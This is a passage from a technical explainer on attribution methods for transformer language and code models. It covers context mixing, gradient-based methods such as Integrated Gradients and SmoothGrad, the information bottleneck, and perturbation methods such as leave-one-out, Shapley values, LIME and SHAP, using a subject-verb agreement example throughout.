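# Attribution methods for transformer language and code models, and how they trace information across layers

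## What attribution asks, and how a transformer mixes its inputs

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network's input, or each component inside the network, contributed to a particular output. The resulting set of scores is called an attribution. In a language model, the scores usually belong to tokens, the units of text or code that the model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) says that people commonly use these scores to debug wrong predictions and look for biases. Nearly all current models of text and code are transformers, and most of the difficulty of attribution comes from how a transformer works.

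In the running example, a model receives "the key to the cabinets" and must continue with "is" or "are". The right verb is "is", because "key" is the head of the subject. "Cabinets" is an agreement attractor, a noun of the opposite number that stands between the head and the verb. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* describes Bock and Miller's experiments, in which people completing such phrases made more errors when the nearer noun differed in number from the head.

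*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned the problem into a test for neural networks. The network is given a sentence up to a present-tense verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper's network, an older recurrent design, erred on 0.83% of all test sentences, but on 6.5% of those where the subject was singular and the last noun before the verb was plural. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) later applied the task to transformers. The task is useful for attribution because grammar determines which word should matter. An attribution for the example gives each of the five words a score, and a reader would expect a high score for "key".

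### One layer, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The equations below describe the version used in GPT-style language models and mostly follow the notation of Ferrando and colleagues.

Each token $i$ starts as an embedding $x_i^0$, a learned vector of $d$ numbers. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to the embedding to give the model information about word order. Each position then has a running vector, and every block in every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

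Layer $l$ first normalises the stream at each position:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i^{l-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2 uses a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean. The original transformer and BERT normalise after each block, while most later models normalise before it. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, each token's contribution also rescales the contributions of all the others, which complicates attribution.

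Next comes attention, the only step that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies $z_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. (This "key" has nothing to do with the word in the example.) The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets the attention weight $a_{ij}$, and the head's output is a weighted sum of values:

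$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)},\qquad \mathrm{head}_h(i)=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. A token can therefore affect a head's output in two ways. Its value vector supplies content for the head to copy. Its key vector helps determine how much the head copies from that token and, because the weights share a denominator, from every other token.

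The stream then takes up the output of the heads, and after that the output of the feed-forward block:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(i),\qquad x_i^l=\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}+g\left(\tilde{z}_iW_{\mathrm{in}}\right)W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $\tilde{z}_i$ is the normalised version of $\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}$ and $g$ is a non-linear function, in the original design one that sets negative numbers to zero. The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It still matters for attribution, because the vector it transforms already holds several tokens, and a non-linear function can respond to a combination of them in a way that no sum of separate responses reproduces.

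After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the stream at the final position $n$ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is one logit for each entry in the vocabulary, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Since the stream is a running sum, the final vector splits without remainder:

$$x_n^L=x_n^0+\sum_{l}\sum_h \mathrm{head}_{l,h}(n)+\sum_l \mathrm{FFN}_l(n)$$

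If we treat the last $\sigma$ as a constant, each logit splits in the same way, so we can calculate exactly how much a given head added directly to the logit of "is". This attributes the logit to components, but tracing their contributions back to the input words is much harder.

### Why depth makes attribution hard

In the example, the prediction comes from the stream at the last position, which belongs to the misleading noun "cabinets". Any information about "key" that the model uses has to reach that position through attention. A head may copy it there directly, or a head in layer 1 may copy the grammatical number of "key" into the stream at "to", where a head at "cabinets" reads it in layer 2. In the second case, the layer 2 attention weights would show "to" as the source, although the information came from "key".

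The number of such routes grows quickly with depth. Information can pass from "key" to "cabinets" through four sequences of positions in two layers and 364 in twelve, not counting the choice of head at each step. Most of these routes presumably carry almost no information, but the architecture alone does not determine which ones do.

The count is only 364 because GPT-style models are decoders, in which each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones. The vector at a position therefore depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states in its problem setup. In the example, the vector at the first "the" depends on that token alone at every layer. BERT is an encoder, in which every position can attend to all positions, so the model fills in a masked word using the text on both sides. With the same five positions,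 twelve encoder layers allow $5^{11}$ routes from "key" to "cabinets", or about 49 million.

This blending is called context mixing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) defines it as the property that information from the context can enter a token's representation at each layer. After one layer, a position holds a blend of several tokens, and later layers combine these blends further.

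Abnar and Zuidema show that this mixing makes attention weights a poor guide to word importance after the first layer. They trained a six-layer encoder on the verb-number task, replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, and it rose only to 0.29 by the last.

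*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT. It used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token influences each internal vector, and scaled the influences on each vector to sum to one. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, at 30% of positions, some other token influenced the vector more than the position's own token did. These shares measure sensitivity to tiny changes rather than amounts of content, but they fall steeply across the layers.

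A finding from *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) looks hard to square with this. Its authors compare, for a single attention block, the size of what arrives from other positions with the size of what a position keeps:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert \text{from context}\rVert}{\lVert \text{from context}\rVert+\lVert \text{from position } i\rVert}$$

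In BERT-style models $r_i$ was considerably below 0.5, so each position mostly keeps its own vector. This differs from Brunner and colleagues' result partly because they add up the sizes of dozens of separate effects, whereas $r_i$ uses the size of their sum, in which opposing contributions cancel. Their gradients also pass through the feed-forward blocks, which $r_i$ leaves out. Modest mixing also compounds across blocks. If a position kept 80% of its vector at each of twelve blocks and the shares simply multiplied, about 7% of the original would remain.

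Mixing does not necessarily erase information about the inputs, however. Brunner and colleagues could match 93% of BERT's final vectors to the right input token in the sentence after a learned linear transformation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for decoders in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For almost all parameter settings, two different prompts never produce the same final vector at the last position. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors. So the vector at "cabinets" almost certainly identifies the whole phrase, including the first "the". This helps little with attribution, because a word can be recoverable from a vector even if the model did not use it to choose the verb.

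### Choosing the target

An attribution needs a target, the quantity whose value it explains. The logit of the predicted token, here "is", is the obvious candidate, but it is high for several reasons at once: a verb fits here, the present tense fits, and the subject is singular. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this problem with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Explanations of "barking" alone usually give most credit to the last word, "from", which accounts for little beyond the "-ing". When Yin and Neubig explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the credit went to "dog", and when the alternative was "walking", it went to "stop".

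Their remedy is to explain a difference of two logits. For the running example the target becomes

$$f_{\text{is}}(x)-f_{\text{are}}(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{is}\mid x)}{P(\text{are}\mid x)}$$

and whatever favours both verbs equally drops out. The difference also has a fixed meaning, which a single logit lacks, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The cost is that someone has to pick the alternative, and a different alternative gives a different explanation.

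The output of interest is often longer than one token, such as a full answer or a line of code, and the usual target is then the log-probability of the whole span, $\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. This complicates attribution compared with the single-token case, because each output token becomes part of the input for the next. A word in the prompt can therefore influence the end of an answer through its beginning.

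### Baselines, faithfulness and plausibility

The plainest attribution is leave-one-out: remove or replace a single token, run the model again, and record the change in the target,

$$A_i=F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i})$$

with $F$ as the target and $x_{\setminus i}$ as the altered input. What goes in the token's place is the baseline, the neutral input against which a method measures the token's effect. Common baselines are a vector of zeros and an "unknown" symbol. The choice affects what the score means. Putting a blank in place of "key" removes the noun altogether, while "keys" as the replacement changes only its number, and the two scores can differ a good deal.

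Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for judging an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The agreement task shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In the corpus that Linzen and colleagues used, 32% of subjects were plural, so a model that ignored its input and always answered "is" would be right about two-thirds of the time. An attribution that highlighted "key" for that model would look convincing, even though the model had ignored the word. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not describe the model's reasoning.

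They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on answers supplied by people. Work on subject-verb agreement often does so anyway. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) scores attributions by whether they point to the verb's subject, counting only sentences that the model gets right. This is reasonable because a model that keeps choosing the correct verb despite attractors must be getting the subject's number from somewhere, so a method that gives the subject no credit has probably missed something. The case is weaker for the rest of the sentence, because if a method gives some credit to a word like "to", grammar alone can't show that the method is wrong.

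The deletion test checks an attribution without human answers by removing the attribution's highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the target falls. A steeper fall counts as evidence that the attribution is faithful. Arras and colleagues trace the test to computer vision, where researchers perturbed pixels in order of relevance before others did the same with words. Its known weakness is that removing tokens may leave a sentence unlike anything the model saw in training.

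### Where the methods differ

Attribution methods measure different things, so their scores can differ even when every calculation is correct. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to a token's embedding, leave-one-out gives the effect of removing the token, and decomposition methods divide the target into shares that add up to it. Suppose the phrase were "this key to the cabinets", where "this" and "key" both mark the singular and either is enough for the model to predict a singular verb. Leave-one-out would score both words near zero, because removing one leaves the other, while a decomposition could divide the credit between them.

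Attribution methods also differ in which parts of the layer they count. The simplest use only attention weights, although most of the parameters in an encoder layer are in the feed-forward block. Others include value vectors, the residual stream and normalisation. Many freeze the attention weights, treating them as constants so that the attention step becomes linear. "Key" then gets credit for the content that a head copies from it, but not for its influence on where the head attends. Among the methods that Arras and colleagues compare, ALTI-Logit and standard layer-wise relevance propagation freeze the attention weights, while the variant AttnLRP does not. Only ALTI-Logit stops tracing when it reaches the output of a feed-forward block.

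The last difference between methods is how they combine layers. Some compute a table of token-to-token contributions for each layer and multiply the tables, as attention rollout does with attention weights. Gradient and relevance methods start at the target and work backward one layer at a time. Leave-one-out doesn't need to combine layers, because it reruns the whole model, but it doesn't show the route by which information from "key" reached the verb.

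## Gradient methods carried over from image models

Researchers developed several common attribution methods for image classifiers and later applied them to text. Most use the gradient, which measures how fast the target changes as each input number changes. Training a neural network requires gradients, so standard software can compute them, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every input.

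Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to find which pixels mattered to a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ its score for class $c$ behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient:

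$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map scores each pixel by the absolute value of its weight. In a colour image, where each pixel has three weights, it uses the largest absolute value. The network's training data didn't include object locations, but the maps still helped to locate objects. Combined with a colour segmentation step, they gave an error rate of 46.4% in a localisation contest where the winning entry's error rate was 29.9%.

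In a transformer, the backward pass carries the gradient from one layer to the layer below by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i^{l-1}}=\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial x_j^{l}}{\partial x_i^{l-1}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j^{l}}$$

Repeating this step down to the embeddings adds up the effects along every route. For "the key to the cabinets", the gradient at "key" covers all 364 sequences of positions in a twelve-layer decoder. The calculation freezes nothing, so it includes the influence of "key" on the attention weights as well as the content that heads copy from it. A gradient at the input therefore accounts for context mixing. But the result is a single total that does not show how much each route contributes, and opposite effects along different routes cancel.

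### From pixels to word embeddings

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't change by a small amount, since there is nothing between "key" and "keys". For text, researchers therefore take the gradient at the token's embedding, whose numbers can vary continuously. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, did this for three recurrent networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three.

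The gradient at "key" is a vector with one number for each embedding dimension, and a reader wants one score per word. Two common ways to get it are

$$A_i^{\text{norm}}=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}F\rVert_2,\qquad A_i^{\text{G}\times\text{I}}=\nabla_{x_i}F\cdot x_i$$

The gradient norm tells us how far the most effective tiny change to the embedding could move the target. It is never negative, so it can't show whether "cabinets" pushes the model towards "is" or "are". The second score, Gradient×Input, has a sign. As Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues explain in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how the output would change if the input became zero. It is thus a cheap approximation to leave-one-out with a zero baseline, and it is exact if the model is linear. (For some networks it also gives the same scores as a basic form of relevance propagation.)

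*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a side effect of multiplying the gradient by the input. If black pixels have the value zero, they always score zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. Word embeddings are rarely all zeros, but the multiplication still tends to give higher scores to words whose embeddings have large norms.

The choice between these scores matters. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted special tokens in the training data that determined the correct label, so they knew which tokens the trained model relied on. With BERT, the gradient norm nearly always ranked these tokens at the top, while the average of the gradient's entries found fewer than half of them, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. Gradient×Input also did poorly on BERT but usually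 did better than the norm on a recurrent network, so how well a method works on one architecture is weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

### Saturation and noise

Li and colleagues also found a case where saliency missed something the model was using. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the first clause had almost no saliency in the simplest of their networks. But that network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have affected the result.

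One way for a gradient to miss an important input is saturation, where the output has stopped responding to further change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, and so is Gradient×Input, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ returned to 0.

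Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x)=(x_k-x'_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

Here $k$ indexes the individual input numbers, and a word's score is the sum over its embedding dimensions. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the integral, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

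SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that an image classifier's gradient could swing sharply between two images that looked identical to a person. They therefore averaged it over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}M_c(x+\epsilon_s),\qquad \epsilon_s\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $M_c$ is the ordinary saliency map. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and more than 50 copies changed little, but the judgement was by eye. SmoothGrad does not cure saturation. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have to move $x$ by five standard deviations to reach the part of the function that slopes.

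Both methods add settings that the user has to choose. Arras and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because a user who doesn't already know the right attribution cannot tune the noise or the baseline.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients by the properties it satisfies, because they could not find an experiment that separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. The first property is completeness. The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline:

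$$\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The scores have the same unit as the target. If the target is the logit difference between "is" and "are", each word's score is the part of the change in that difference attributed to that word.

The second property is implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, an attribution method should give them the same scores. Gradients satisfy this automatically, because a derivative depends only on the function and not on the steps that compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues show how other methods fail with two small networks:

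$$\begin{aligned}f&=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\right)\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\right)\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negative numbers to zero. The two always agree, but at $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ relevance propagation gives them different attributions. So does DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues that compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input.

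This axiom makes sense for scores on input words. It cannot apply to scores for attention heads or other components, because two networks that compute the same function may have entirely different components. Explaining how a particular model arrived at "is" requires a method that depends on the implementation.

The axioms also leave some choices open, since any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy both properties. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results depend on fixing the class of methods and the path in advance. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging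 over the orders in which the inputs could change from zero to their actual values gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective.

### The baseline problem for text

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid input and contains no object. Text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector at every position because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, though they acknowledge that no actual text produces such an input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in Integrated Gradients scores on a question-answering example and suggests that the zero baseline may be the cause.

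The main alternatives use special tokens: the padding token that fills short texts up to a fixed length, the token for unknown words, or the mask token that BERT learns to replace with a suitable word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against padding because its untrained embedding could happen to lie closer to some words than to others. The mask token, by contrast, has stood in for all kinds of words during training. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares the two by checking how close the model's output is to zero when the input consists entirely of masks or entirely of padding. For inputs of 25 to 100 tokens, the output was 0.05 to 0.08 with masks and 0.69 to 1.12 with padding. The mask was also usually the best baseline in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, although Integrated Gradients still did much worse than the gradient norm.

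Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose between them. The choice of baseline changes the total that the scores divide up. If the model's output on the padding baseline is 0.69, the scores account only for the difference between the actual output and 0.69.

GPT-style decoders have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gets around this by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. This training teaches the model to treat the mask as missing information, which ordinary decoders never learn to do with zeros or padding.

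### Paths through real words

The straight line from the baseline to the input causes problems in language models even when the baseline is good. The points between a black picture and a photograph are darker versions of the photograph, which are still images. The vectors between the mask embedding and the embedding of "key", however, do not correspond to any word, so the model's gradients there may have little to do with its behaviour on language.

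*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line used in Integrated Gradients with a path whose points lie close to real words. Each coordinate must move from the baseline's value to the word's value without reversing direction. The method outperformed Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* also spaces the points evenly before moving them towards nearby words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that searching for neighbouring words makes this approach computationally demanding. The approach also solves only part of the problem, because a sequence can have a word near every position without being near any sensible sentence.

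*Sequential Integrated Gradients* keeps the sentence mostly intact. It starts from the full sentence with a single word masked and moves only that word along a straight line to its real embedding. It then repeats this for every word. Completeness has a striking consequence here. Summed over the embedding dimensions $k$, the score for word $i$ must equal

$$\sum_k \mathrm{SIG}_{i,k}=F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i})$$

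which is exactly the leave-one-out score with a mask as the replacement. Two runs of the model would give the same number without any gradients. The integration adds only a breakdown by embedding dimension, which few users need.

### Gradients at an intermediate layer

A program can stop the backward pass early and read off the gradient at layer $l$ instead of at the embeddings. The Grad-CAM method made this popular for image models, where a unit in a late layer still responds mostly to one region of the picture. In a transformer, a late position no longer stands for one word, and the chain rule shows what the shortcut leaves out:

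$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i^{0}}=\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial x_j^{l}}{\partial x_i^{0}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j^{l}}$$

The last factor, the gradient at layer $l$, describes how the rest of the model responds to the vector at position $j$. The factor in brackets describes how input word $i$ shaped that vector, which is the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. A layer-level gradient omits the bracketed factor. After the last layer of a decoder, the prediction depends only on the vector at the final position, so in the running example all the gradient falls on "cabinets", regardless of which input words shaped that vector.

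*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which scores earlier positions at several layers and aggregates the scores. At each layer, it takes the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. It uses this gradient, together with a measure of how well each earlier position's key matches the query, to weight that position's value vector. The resulting scores show which positions the last one read from and whether their content helped the prediction, but they don't trace that content back to the words it came from.

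### The information bottleneck

Schulz and colleagues developed another method for image classifiers, which measures how much information a prediction needs. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, adapted it to BERT. The method adds noise to the output of one chosen layer and finds out, for each input text separately, how much noise every number can take before the prediction suffers. Each entry $X_k$ of the layer's output becomes

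$$T_k=\lambda_kX_k+(1-\lambda_k)\,\epsilon_k,\qquad 0\le\lambda_k\le1$$

where the noise $\epsilon_k$ has the same mean $m_k$ and variance $s_k^2$ as the original values. An optimiser then chooses the $\lambda_k$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_k \mathrm{KL}_k$$

The first term is the model's ordinary prediction loss. $\mathrm{KL}_k$ measures how far the distribution of $T_k$ differs from pure noise, and so puts an upper limit on the information that gets through. For normally distributed noise it works out as

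$$\mathrm{KL}_k=-\log(1-\lambda_k)+\tfrac12\left[(1-\lambda_k)^2+\lambda_k^2\frac{(X_k-m_k)^2}{s_k^2}-1\right]$$

which is zero when noise replaces the entry completely. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of information, and a token's score is the sum of $\mathrm{KL}_k$ over the entries at its position.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE). They compared it with Integrated Gradients, with random scores and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for copies of the text with words missing. With the bottleneck after layer 9, removing the top 11% of tokens lowered the probability of the target class on IMDB by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for Integrated Gradients and 0.038 for LIME. The bottleneck also did best on MNLI and RTE, but it did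 worse than Integrated Gradients and LIME on AG News.

The choice of layer made a large difference. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the best attributions came from bottlenecks after layers 1, 8 and 9 of BERT. Jiang and colleagues suggest that layer 1 works well because its positions still represent separate words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite work showing that BERT can stop there and predict nearly as well as with all twelve layers. The reviews were part of the IMDB test data, so some of the method's lead on IMDB may come from using a layer that happened to suit that data.

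The scores from layer 9 have the same limitation as layer-level gradients, since they describe positions after nine layers have mixed information between them. Deleting the word at a high-scoring position damaged the prediction, which suggests that positions in BERT still correspond to their own words closely enough for the scores to be useful. But a word whose information had passed to another position by layer 9 could still receive too little credit.

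### Gradient methods on recent decoders

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, used deletion tests on stories and German–English translation to compare gradient methods on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with one to four billion parameters. The plain gradient norm and Gradient×Input gave broadly similar results. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline roughly matched Gradient×Input on the Qwen models but did much worse on some of the others. It also needed about 20 times as much computation as the gradient norm.

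Integrated Gradients can give high scores to the first few tokens of a text. This has been traced to the start of the path, where all the embeddings are close to zero and the gradients are large and fall mostly on those tokens. The cause appears to be the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention weight on the start of a text whatever it contains. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 predicted that a person was "liberal". The gradient norm highlighted the word "Columbia" earlier in the text, while Integrated Gradients scored the opening words higher.

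Normalisation may add to the effect. Scaling an embedding down by a factor $\alpha$ also scales its mean and standard deviation by $\alpha$. The normalised vector passed to the first attention block therefore stays almost the same until $\alpha$ is so small that a small constant in the formula matters, while the gradient through that step grows as $1/\alpha$. The inputs with the smallest $\alpha$ on the path would then contribute the most to the attribution. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of its entries. This discards the signs and completeness, so their results don't directly test the standard form of the method.

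Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the target of the gradient. One variant takes the gradient of the length of the model's final vector, which governs how confident the prediction is. Another uses the direction in which changing that vector would most alter the probabilities of all next tokens. Both need only one backward pass and no choice of output word. The better of the two beat the strongest older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the margin was often small. The clear exception was Gemma-3 4B on translation, where Integrated Gradients performed best. They suggest that Gemma's mix of short-range and full-range attention layers may be responsible.

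## Removing and replacing words to measure their effect

The idea behind leave-one-out also came from image models. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested whether a classifier was finding the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. It covered each part of the image in turn with a grey square and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

With text, the method removes a word instead of covering a patch. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n+1$ runs of the model, one for the original and one for each altered copy. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on a commercial model that users can reach only through an interface, if the interface returns probabilities. But removing words one at a time shows little about how they act together.

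### How to share out an interaction

Suppose a sentiment model gives a score of 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", +2 to "good" and −2 to "not good". Leave-one-out starts from the full phrase and takes away one word:

$$A_{\text{not}}=-2-2=-4,\qquad A_{\text{good}}=-2-(-1)=-1$$

Both numbers correctly give the effect of a single deletion. Deleting "not" would raise the score by 4, and deleting "good" would raise it by 1. The number for "good" is negative because adding the word after "not" lowers the score. However, the two numbers add up to −5, while the whole phrase scores only 2 points below the empty text.

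The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the words. Their separate effects, −1 and +2, add up to +1, but the phrase scores −2, so the interaction contributes −3. Leave-one-out includes the full −3 in each word's score and so counts it twice.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, counts it once. It adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that each word makes when it arrives. "Not" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by −4 if it comes after "good", so its Shapley value is −2.5. "Good" changes the score by +2 or by −1, which averages to +0.5. The two values add up to −2, and each word has taken half of the interaction. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ words,

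$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\right]$$

where $F(S)$ is the target when only the words in $S$ are present. The value of +0.5 for "good" is harder to interpret than the leave-one-out score. It doesn't predict the effect of any particular edit, since adding "good" either raises the score by 2 or lowers it by 1. It is a fair share of the total under a particular rule for sharing, and a reader who took it to mean that "good" makes this phrase more positive would be wrong.

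### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction by fitting a simpler model to it. The simpler model has one switch $z_i$ for each word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, and adds up a fixed weight for each word that is present:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

LIME is the older of the two. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier of images or text. For an image, each switch greys out a patch of similar pixels. For a text, it removes a word. The method runs the classifier on many randomly thinned copies of the input and chooses the weights that minimise

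$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\left(F(z)-g(z)\right)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original text $x$. Copies that keep most of the text therefore count for more. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight, to keep the explanation short.

The user chooses the number of copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing example. In one of their tests, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

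LIME's scores depend on the width $\sigma$ of the weighting. Fitted to all four versions of "not good", LIME with a very narrow weighting would ignore the empty text and give the leave-one-out scores, −4 for "not" and −1 for "good". A very wide weighting would count them all equally and give −2.5 and +0.5. Widths in between give scores in between, and the method does not determine which width is right.

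Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use axioms to choose the weights. They require that the weights add up to the model's actual output, that a missing feature gets zero weight, and that a feature's weight never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Among additive explanations, only the Shapley values meet all three requirements, and Lundberg and Lee call the resulting weights SHAP values. As with Integrated Gradients, this uniqueness holds only within the class of methods that the axioms allow.

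Exact Shapley values need the model's output on all $2^n$ subsets of the words. That means 32 runs for "the key to the cabinets" and more than a billion for a sentence of 30 words. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate them with Kernel SHAP, which is LIME with a different weighting and no limit on the number of words:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of words present. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fitted model has to match the real one on both. For the other subsets, a sample is enough for an estimate.

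### Replacing a word instead of deleting it

All of these methods need a rule for what "missing" means. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, $F(S)$ is the expected output given the words that remain, averaged over what the missing words might have been. Their practical versions simplify this by treating the features as independent. Words are far from independent, and deleting them often leaves a text nobody would write, which is also a problem for deletion tests. Two methods for language models use a model's predictions to fill in the missing words.

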